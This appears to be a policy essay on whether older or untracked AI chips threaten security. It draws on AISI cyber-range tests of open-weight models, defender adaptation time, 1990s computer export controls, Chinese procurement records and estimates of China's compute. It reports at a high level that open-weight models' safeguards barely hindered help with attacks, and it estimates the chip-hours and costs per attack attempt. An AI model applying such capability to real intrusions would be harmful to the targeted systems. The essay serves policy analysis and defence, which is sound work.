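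That was still a meaningful difference in July. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of the 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview had completed three months earlier. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April result between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce such a large jump. There is some evidence that they have found it difficult. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, and found it the best open-weight model so far at hacking. But it was far behind the leading American models and failed the hardest levels of a test based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the most difficult tasks, the lag may be longer than seven months.

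Safeguards do little to widen the gap. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, and AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the other two models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

### The time defenders get

A good reply in support of the relative argument is that defenders can use the critical period to prepare, with better models than the attackers will have. AISI calls this period preparation time, and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer".

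Toner suggests ways to use it. Governments could help power grid and water system operators improve their security, encourage software companies to build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive products, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To counter biological threats, they could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and pay for vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. Most of these measures would work without any AI, so the reply doesn't depend on defensive uses of AI overcoming harmful ones.

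Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They divide adaptation measures into those that avoid harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* applies this scheme to AI-written scam emails. The threat of prosecution might help avoid harmful use by deterring some criminals, a filter that catches the messages defends against it, and a bank that refunds victims remedies the damage. Such measures raise the level of capability an attacker needs or limit the damage after a successful attack, but they don't reduce what an old chip can do.

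In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by initially restricting access to Mythos Preview. It announced the model alongside Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of the effort to secure critical software at over $100 million. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for insecure settings in their own cloud systems.

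One company's restraint can delay misuse only for a limited time. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and AISI dates both models' jump in ability to April 2026. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can watch for misuse. The release of an open-weight equivalent matters more, and AISI estimates that this comes four to seven months after the frontier model.

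Whether this buffer is long enough depends on what defenders have to do. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a hospital may take years to replace a machine that no longer receives updates. Researchers have worked on universal flu vaccines for decades. The buffer also doesn't begin until somebody notices the new capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not happen straight away if developers don't test thoroughly.

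In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models trailed by only a few months, the buffer was over by about the end of that year, when few of the measures on her list could have been complete. The laboratory trial suggests that such models helped less than many people had feared, which in effect gives defenders more time than they had planned for.

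Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open equivalents, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts sooner. She doesn't claim that these measures will always be enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would particularly benefit owners of old chips, who could apply it to models they had already downloaded.

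### Where a stronger model helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance between attack and defence when both sides invest more. One of their models is about "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose that a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D at random and fixes them. The expected number of zero days, S, is then:

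S = A × (1 − D/N)

The formula applies as long as neither side has found every flaw. The table gives some results for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | Expected zero days | Share of the attacker's finds that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 50% |

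When an attacker and a defender put in equal effort, increasing that effort helps the attacker at first, because the two tend to find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in a model of ground invasions.

The last two rows are more relevant to old chips. In both, the defender has found half the flaws. An attacker who finds 10 flaws has a fifth of the defender's ability, and an attacker who finds one has a fiftieth. In each case, the attacker can still exploit half the flaws they find. A weaker attacker finds fewer flaws, but the defender's lead does not close the ones the defender missed. To be protected, the defender must have found and fixed nearly all of them. A frontier model helps if it makes that possible.

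The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, which may be too pessimistic. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show. The best case for the relative argument in cybersecurity is that a software company can run every available open-weight model on its own code before release and fix what an attacker with the same model would probably have found.

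Other assumptions are too optimistic. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win in the long run only if it can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Users also have to install the fixes. If a developer fixes all 100 flaws but a hospital installs only 80 of the fixes, an attacker who finds 10 of the flaws at random can still expect two to work there.

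Garfinkel and Dafoe describe two conditions that are together sufficient for defenders to win at high levels of investment. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and the defender must be able to protect every point at once. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, on average two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and 20 in an attack of a hundred. In this kind of contest, growth in investment on both sides continues to favour the attacker.

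Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, while Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology strongly favours the attacker. Biological defences differ a lot in how well they meet the same conditions. A vaccine for a single disease protects against one kind of attack and takes time to make and distribute, so defending against one disease after another is rather like intercepting missiles. DNA screening could come closer to covering everything, but only if every supplier takes part. Protective equipment and drugs that work against many pathogens best meet the second condition because they cover many kinds of attack at once. A frontier model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but factories would still have to produce it and clinics would have to give it to people. Toner thinks defending with newer models can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it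 as one part of preparing rather than a substitute for it.

Pilz and colleagues expect the defender's advantage to be greatest against individuals and smaller against authoritarian states or irresponsible companies, which could train models closer to the frontier. Even where better models no longer bring much benefit, a large company can run many more copies of a model for defence than a small group can for attack.

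*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects to this way of thinking, arguing that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence and that their effects depend mostly on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely. The objection is strongest for governments, which can threaten each other and negotiate. It is weaker for a terrorist group that responds to neither, and the essay concedes that its lessons don't fully apply to biotechnology.

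### How many chips an attack needs

The prices in AISI's July report roughly indicate how much computing an AI-run attack requires. An attempt on one of its ranges could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At the developers' advertised prices, that cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, the cost per task was $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

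At a rental price of about $2 an hour, $46 pays for 23 hours on one H100. A private group would probably need more chip time, because large providers use their chips more efficiently by serving many customers at once, and some may sell below cost. But even if the group needed ten times as many hours, one server with eight H100s could do the work in 29 hours. A model too large for one server's memory, such as Qwen3.8-Max, would need about 40 chips.

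Help with biology takes even less computing. The heaviest user in Hong and colleagues' trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. At GLM-5.2's average price in the range test, those tokens would cost about 64 cents.

The number of chips starts to matter when someone wants to attack many targets at once. At 23 H100-hours per attempt, 1,000 attempts a day would need about 960 H100s. Based on V4-Pro's price, the same number of attempts would need only about 25, though V4-Pro is weaker at hacking. Tracking chips would therefore do very little to prevent a single attack, but it might limit the size of a criminal campaign, at least until better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

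Finding groups this small would be extremely difficult. If no government can identify the owners of 1 per cent of the Hopper chips sold by October 2025, as in the earlier illustration, those chips could fill 5,000 servers of eight chips or 1,000 clusters of 40. Even the strict MIRI draft doesn't cover a server as small as eight chips. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, though they could limit who builds the huge clusters needed for frontier training. She adds that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, and proposals to track AI chips don't cover most gaming laptops.

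The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse for weapons or enforce safeguards on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. This criticism understates the value of chip controls a little, since they can still delay the training of a dangerous model and give society more time to prepare. But once the weights are public, other checks are more likely to work, such as DNA companies screening orders and refusing dangerous ones, which they can do however many chips the customer owns.

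## Military use: evidence from procurement records and past supercomputers

For much of the 1990s, the United States required exporters to get a licence for any computer above a set speed, and officials repeatedly had to change that limit as computers improved. The Commerce and Defense departments eventually sponsored a study of where the limit should be. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) devised a method that also suits AI chips. They identified what a military wants to do and then estimated the least computing power it would need.

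### Drawing a line between two bounds

The export rules rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Like today's TPP, the rating depended only on the hardware. For scientific calculations, one Mtops is roughly a million floating-point operations per second. The US threshold was 195 Mtops from 1991 and 1,500 Mtops from 1994.

Goodman and colleagues argued that such a threshold makes sense only while three conditions hold: some problem of great military importance requires a powerful computer, a country of concern has the skills to use the answer, and governments can keep that country from getting the computer.

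Goodman and colleagues then looked for two bounds. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer control or that countries of concern already had. Machines were hard to control if they were small, easy to upgrade and sold by the thousand through many dealers. They assumed that a new model of this kind would become uncontrollable within two years of its launch. The upper bound was the speed needed for the least demanding military use that required a machine faster than the lower bound. A threshold between these bounds would protect every military use that controls could still protect, without making companies seek licences for machines that anybody could buy.

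To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked engineers for the least computing power that would do the job. People rarely think about their computers this way, since most want a faster one, and the team admitted that the answers could be rather subjective. They had only about three months, and for most of the roughly 700 Defense Department uses they reviewed, they relied on a database of the machines people had and the ones they wanted in the future. The table gives some of the cases they examined more closely.

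| Military use | Computer in use or planned (Mtops) | Estimated minimum (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Designing a competitor to the B-2 stealth bomber | 189 | 189 |
| Designing a candidate for a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Detecting fast, low-flying missiles from a ship | about 13,000 | 7,400 |
| Modelling underwater sound in shallow seas | up to 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
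| Forecasting local weather in 45-kilometre detail | 10,625 | over 10,000 |

The F-117A's designers had more than 200 times the computing power that Lockheed's own scientists considered the minimum necessary. A military's computing power can therefore be a poor guide to what its projects need. The designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was enough for a basic nuclear design. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 Mtops as well as data from nuclear tests. Without that data, even the fastest computers of the time would probably not have been enough.

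In mid-1995 the fastest uncontrollable computers ran at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. More than two thirds of the weapons research and testing uses with adequate data needed less than that. Basic nuclear design and much code-breaking, the two uses that had justified the controls during the Cold War, also needed less. One group of more demanding uses began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000. Goodman and colleagues advised the government to set the control threshold near one of its two bounds and review it at least once a year. A threshold of 7,000 would leave very few more uses uncontrolled than a threshold of 4,000.

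### When ordinary machines passed the line

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the major changes to computer export controls that President Clinton announced in October 1995. By 1998, civilian buyers in some countries of concern needed a licence only for computers above 7,000 Mtops, according to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1998). That threshold was probably already out of date, since Goodman and colleagues had expected uncontrollable machines to reach about 7,600 Mtops in 1997. Young's *HPC Report* (1998) reproduced a Commerce Department press release confirming another of their forecasts, that computers faster than 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997.

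Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become difficult to find a use that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern and very hard to carry out on the computers that country could already get. Their study was much of the basis for further changes in 1999.

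By the time the threshold for countries of concern had reached 28,000 Mtops, auditors judged the system ineffective. In a later GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, they explained that a buyer could link many slower machines that needed no licence and get more computing power than the rules allowed in a single machine. A January 2001 rule raised the threshold again, according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*.

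The threshold had by then risen more than 140-fold in under ten years, and each increase gave up control over uses that needed computing performance between the old limit and the new one. The government had to raise the threshold because it could not enforce the old one. If it had cared only about keeping certain capabilities from its rivals, it would have wanted to lower the threshold as programmers found more efficient methods.

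Goodman and colleagues pointed out that once somebody has solved a problem of a given size on a particular computer, a comparable computer can always solve it again. Better software only reduces the computing power needed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most of the US military's communications network in the region ran on workstations rated at 21 to 53 Mtops. The network couldn't cope in late 1990, but software improvements alone had it working efficiently on the same hardware by the time the ground attack began in February.

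A single AI chip could now handle the most demanding computing jobs of 1995. One submarine design project used a Cray C916, rated at 21,125 Mtops, for calculations that took 10 to 20 hours each and had to run at least 2,000 times, or 20,000 to 40,000 hours in total. Goodman and colleagues saw little chance that a country of concern could do the same work on computers free of export controls. An H200 GPU peaks at about 34 trillion operations per second on the 64-bit numbers used in such simulations, about 1,600 times the Cray's rating. The submarine program ran badly on parallel machines, so somebody would have to rewrite it for the H200, which is also parallel. Even if the new version used the H200 only a hundredth as efficiently as the old one used the Cray, one chip would finish the work in 7 to 15 weeks.

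### What Chinese procurement records show

Buying and selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so public institutions record their purchases fairly openly. Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite ban* (2024) described small batches bought by military bodies, state AI institutes and universities over the previous year. Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* (2024) identified ten buyers of servers with restricted chips from a review of hundreds of tenders. They included a state-run aviation research centre and a space science centre, as well as the Hubei Earthquake Administration. Nvidia replied that these products had been widely available before the restrictions and were a negligible fraction of its worldwide sales. Reuters could not tell whether the sellers had used stock from before the restrictions,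 so some of the chips may have reached China legally.

In November 2026, Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* provided more detailed evidence from 26 of that year's procurement and corporate records. The university, Northwestern Polytechnical in Xi'an, does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2001. In October 2026, it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000).

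The university had also signed five contracts to rent computing during the year. Two of them, each for seven months, gave its cybersecurity school access to servers with eight H200s each for fine-tuning models and reinforcement learning. The university also rented eight A100s and eight A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. Another of its institutes wanted at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

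Other buyers chose similar chips. Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800s. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, Wuhan University of Technology bought one H100 and four A100s, and a public institution in Shenzhen chose a supplier for six A100s.

If each rental covered one server, the orders that Reuters quantifies total 76 chips. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites. Fifty-four of the 76 were A100s or A800s, from a generation Nvidia introduced in 2020. Chips of that age still have buyers, although some may have chosen them because newer ones were hard to get.

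Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice the $25,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Hopper-generation chips. Its cybersecurity school seems to have rented H200s for about 10.8 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour, again assuming one server per contract. A separate award to another university listed H800s, the Chinese version of the H100, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. For comparison, OpenAI paid about $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent in 2025. The controls may therefore have raised the purchase price of these chips, but they did not make renting them expensive.

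Sixteen H200s running for seven months at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, around 1/170 of the number used to train GPT-4. That is far too few to train a frontier model but plenty for the fine-tuning that the contracts describe.

Chinese agencies must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, so most of these chips probably exist. The records give little information about where the suppliers got them or where the rented servers are. They also don't show what the chips achieved, such as whether a missile became more accurate. The two H200s went to Northwestern Polytechnical's management school. The simulation contract is more suggestive of military use, because fluid dynamics and structural mechanics were among the most important kinds of weapons computing that Goodman and colleagues found in 1995. Twenty-four A100s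 have roughly 11,000 times the rated speed of the Cray C916. But civil engineers and carmakers run the same kinds of simulation.

Public procurement records show that institutions with military ties can get small amounts of restricted computing, but not how much computing the Chinese military has. Secret purchases would not appear in the records, and a search for restricted Nvidia chips would miss military work done on Chinese chips.

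### Uses with a fixed floor

Some military uses need only a fixed minimum of computing power, however much the opponent has. Weapons simulation is the clearest example. A shape that hides an aircraft from a particular radar will hide it regardless of how many chips the radar's owner has.

Designers can also make do with less computing power by taking more time. Goodman and colleagues found that most weapons research programmes could manage with less capable equipment if they were not on a tight schedule. One US project to detect submarines without using sound ran its calculations overnight. Each job would have taken up to two weeks on a cluster of workstations and lost some accuracy. The project's staff considered this unacceptable "by U.S. standards", but a country with no better option might accept it.

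Image recognition requires more computing power for training than for use. The submarine-detection project needed about 2,000 to 4,600 Mtops for development, but the finished onboard sensor was expected to need only about 500. A group could train a model to recognise vehicles on old data-centre chips and then run it on a much smaller device. The ImageNet classifier that cost $5 to train in 2021 suggests that training can be very cheap, although a military would also need pictures of the right targets in bad light and bad weather.

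Once a drone's guidance model has been trained, running it on board depends even less on older AI chips. A small drone can't supply nearly enough power for a data-centre chip, so it has to carry a low-power processor. A government that located every old H100 could still miss a trained guidance model, which its owner can copy onto thousands of these processors.

An opponent can raise these floors by changing its equipment. The B-2's competitor needed over 200 times as much computing as the F-117A because it had to avoid radars in a different frequency range. The later F-22 fighter had to counter a greater variety of radars, and its designers used a 958-Mtops Cray. Similarly, a drone that can recognise a tank may fail once crews use better camouflage or decoys. For these uses, as for network defences, the opponent's fielded equipment matters more than the frontier.

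### Uses decided by the opponent

Electronic warfare means using radio signals to find, jam or deceive an opponent's equipment, and success depends on how quickly each side adapts. A jammer that defeats a radar one day may be useless the next if the radar's operators change its signal overnight. An old chip can still run the existing jamming program, but a side that takes a week to write a new one will be behind for most of the war.

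Planning speed works in much the same way. In 1995 American commanders wanted to operate inside the enemy's "decision cycle", which meant gathering information, understanding it and acting on it before the enemy could. If one army's software takes an hour to compare possible plans and the other's takes ten minutes, the slower army is at a disadvantage, even if an hour would have been very fast a few years earlier. Goodman and colleagues thought that the value of such systems depended at least as much on doctrine, the way a military organises and trains itself to fight, as on computing power.

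Weather forecasting has both an absolute and a relative threshold. A forecast at 45-kilometre resolution took a little over 10,000 Mtops in 1995 and would take no more today, and it is enough to keep a commander from launching an air assault into a storm. But the side with the longest and most detailed forecasts has an advantage in choosing when to attack, and Goodman and colleagues saw no feasible countermeasure to an enemy's better forecasts. Routine ten-day forecasts at 5-kilometre resolution would have taken a machine rated at well over 100,000 Mtops. An army with an old computer can still avoid attacking in a storm, but it can lose the initiative to an army with a newer one.

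Cyber operations also involve both absolute and relative thresholds, since an attacker has to overcome the target's actual defences, as the tests in the last section showed. The number of attacks is more clearly a matter of relative strength. Each attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks took roughly 23 chip-hours. At that rate, Northwestern Polytechnical could make about 17 attempts a day with its sixteen rented H200s, while OpenAI could have made about 1.8 million a day with the computing power it had at the end of 2025.

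Large numbers of AI agents would also matter in other military work, such as searching intercepted messages or controlling many drones. The number of agents a side can run is roughly proportional to its computing power, so old chips lose their military value fastest in this kind of work. Diminishing returns could still make a tenfold advantage worth much less than it sounds. For example, once a staff has enough agents to read every intercepted message the same day, it gains little by adding more.

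### Small purchases and frontier models

The 2026 records give some support to the view that most military AI needs little computing. A university that works on missiles and aircraft ordered individual servers, and the uses listed in the contracts fit that scale. Goodman and colleagues found the same pattern in 1995, when most weapons research could run on machines much slower than the fastest of the day.

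But small purchases don't prove that the buyers needed little computing power. According to Goodman and colleagues, developers of US command systems in the 1990s worked with what they could get rather than what would have been best. A blacklisted Chinese university may be doing the same, and might have ordered thousands of H200s if it could have bought them openly.

The opposing view is that frontier models are changing how much computing a military needs. Reuters reports that some US lawmakers believe Nvidia's most powerful chips can speed up China's work on weapons design, intelligence analysis and military modernisation. AISI's tests are firmer evidence, at least for cyber operations, because the open-weight GLM-5.2 usually stalled partway through a simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview could complete.

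Northwestern Polytechnical rented far too few chips to close that gap by training a rival to Mythos Preview. Their combined memory of about 2.3 terabytes was even slightly too small to hold the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the near-frontier open model, at 8 bits per parameter. A military that wants to run the best available hacking model on its own servers therefore needs more than a few old machines, and it needs somebody to release or steal the weights.

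Goodman and colleagues expected something like this. They warned against assuming that no demanding uses would be left once every existing use could run on ordinary computers. People had once predicted that the world would need fewer than a dozen machines like ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, but as old problems became easy, engineers found new ones that took all the computing they could get.

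The low-compute view is more convincing for weapons design, image recognition and drone guidance, where a working system stays useful until the opponent changes something. The frontier view is more convincing for cyber operations and large numbers of agents. Intelligence analysis and planning are harder to place, because purchase records don't show how well a smaller model would have done the same job. To find out, a government would have to ask its own analysts and officers how little computing power would be enough, as Goodman and colleagues asked engineers in 1995. In 1998, GAO found that nuclear weapons were the only area in which officials had worked out how particular countries might use powerful computers and how fast those computers would have to be.

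## US–China competition: compute estimates and export rules

Unlike a group limited to a few servers, China can pool hundreds of thousands of chips, run them for years and keep adding more. US officials therefore worry mainly about how China's computing power compares with America's, and most of their export rules since 2022 aim to protect the American lead. Old chips could weaken that lead if they make up much of China's stock, but nobody knows exactly how large that stock is.

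### Estimates of China's computing power

Analysts estimate China's AI compute by adding up four sources: American chips bought legally, smuggled American chips, chips designed in China, and capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, published an estimate in October 2026. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary by ServerNews, gives the total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. About 1 million of the current total is rented, and IFP expects rented capacity to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to rented capacity and another fifth to smuggling. That leaves roughly 2.6 million H100-equivalents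 of legal imports and domestic chips.

An earlier count, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, used the same four sources and came to about 2.7 million, roughly an eighth of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. A later ChinaTalk article with the same title worked from what China's chips are used for. It estimated that chatbots, video generation, surveillance and all other uses of finished models need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running non-stop. At 55 per cent utilisation this takes 431,000 H100s, and training takes another 128,000. The article assumed that only 20 per cent of China's whole stock is at work at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million.

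The two results are almost identical, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The writer thinks anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent of the chips could plausibly be in use, which gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

China's National Data Administration reported 1.59 million petaFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One petaFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of one H100, so the total equals about 1.6 million H100s. If the agency used 8-bit speed, the total equals half as many.

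| Estimate | Date | Millions of H100-equivalents | Includes capacity rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 0.8 to 1.6 | Probably not |
| Epoch AI (implied by its smuggling estimate, below) | End of 2025 | about 2 | No |
| ChinaTalk's first count | Early 2026 | 2.7 | Yes |
| IFP | October 2026 | 4.6 | Yes |
| ChinaTalk's later model (implied by its rental estimate, below) | November 2026 | about 6 | Yes |

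Some of the rise during 2026 reflects new chips, and some probably reflects different methods.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) on indictments and investigative reporting. The documented cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power.

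The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, which includes power for the rest of the data centre, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100 equivalents would be higher if many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more computation per watt.

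Nanos and colleagues' public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships a product next. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers sell for that much.

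They value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that buys about 220,000 chips, which would need about 0.3 gigawatts if each used as much power as an H100. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts comes from earlier years, other routes and the firm's private sources, so outsiders can't check it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar but smaller discrepancy, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

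Rented capacity is even harder to count, because the chips never enter China. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, warned that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by over 60 per cent. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented capacity at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That was a fifth of China's total but a third of the capacity it could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk describes its figures as illustrative. Epoch AI tracks foreign sites with links to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of that capacity.

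### Old chips in China's stock

Almost every chip in China is legacy compute in the strict sense, since nobody outside the country has a way to track it. The share that is old in years is less certain, but the estimates above give a rough figure. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting rented capacity. By IFP's count it had about 3.6 million in October 2026 and will have about 6 million at the end of 2027. Chips from 2025 or earlier would then make up 56 per cent of the domestic stock in October 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. Their share of the world's stock falls faster on Epoch AI's trend, to 38 per cent at the end of 2026 and 15 per cent a year later, because China is adding new chips more slowly than the world as a whole.

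Old American chips can remain among the best available in China long after American companies have replaced theirs. David Feith of the Hudson Institute writes that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In 2025, Chinese developers planned 39 data centres with over 115,000 H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model on a cluster of 50,000 Hopper chips, 30,000 of them H20s, a weakened version that Nvidia made for China.

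Absolute and relative thresholds can lead to different judgements of risk, as projections of Huawei's output show. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a very optimistic scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. China would have far more computing power than before, but it would be further behind, because Huawei's total output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. Nvidia would be growing faster and improving its chips more.

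### The largest possible lead

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new goal for export controls. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Both policies are relative, because they judge chip exports by the US lead over China. Under the old policy, the United States could sell better chips as its own improved, provided the gap stayed the same. Under the new one, no gap is large enough, and every extra H100 in China slightly reduces the lead, however old the chip is. Officials therefore can't use the new policy to decide when an old chip has become harmless.

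The usual argument for such a lead, which Feith makes, is that the side with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. For instance, one copy of Qwen3.8-Max needs about 40 H100s, so China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents could run 115,000 copies. If the United States has 72 per cent of the 53 million expected worldwide at the end of 2026, or about 38 million, it could run 950,000. Old chips add to these totals as long as they work. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the number of chips multiplied by their quality is what matters, and that a larger number of weaker chips can compensate for their lower speed if they are reasonably sophisticated.

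Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper about AI leadership in 2028, that Chinese developers have stayed close only through their talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale copying of American models. Anthropic competes with those developers, so its support for the controls also serves its own interests.

### When a rival's gain is a loss

A state doesn't always benefit from a bigger lead over its rival. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the political scientist Robert Powell studied when a state should refuse a deal that makes it richer because its rival would gain more. The states in his model care only about their own wealth, so they worry about a rival's gains only when the rival could use them to win by force, which depends on how costly fighting is.

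Suppose, for example, that two countries start with 10 units of wealth each, and a trade deal would leave the first with 11 and the second with 18. Suppose also that the winner of a war takes everything, and that each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its wealth. After the deal, the second country would have a 73 per cent chance of winning and could expect 21.1 of the 29 units, less the cost of fighting. If war costs it less than 3.1 units, it gains by attacking. The first country can then expect at most 7.9 units, less than the 10 it started with, so it should refuse the deal. If war costs the second country more, it stays at peace and the first should accept, even though its rival gains eight times as much.

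The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a full war would be ruinous for either. In Powell's terms, this is a reason to care less about relative gains. But a government can use force in other ways, such as breaking into a rival's networks or threatening its trade, without risking its own cities. Cyber operations are also one of the areas where more AI agents would help most. The relative argument is therefore stronger for computing power that China could use in cyber operations than for chips that run shopping apps. Export rules can't easily separate the two uses, since the same chips can do both.

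### Close behind with fewer chips

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but so far China's best models score about as well as American models did only six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

That ratio can't come from the same count as IFP's 4.6 million, because 16 times 4.6 million is 74 million, more than the world is likely to have at the end of 2026. ServerNews describes the ratio as an advantage in computing for training. Dividing the 38 million H100-equivalents in the United States by 4.6 million gives a ratio of about eight. If frontier developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a follower with an eighth of the computing power should be nine months behind, and one with a sixteenth about a year. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to only about a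 4.3-fold gap in computing power. Distillation and published research probably explain much of the difference, and Chinese companies may also put a larger share of their chips into training.

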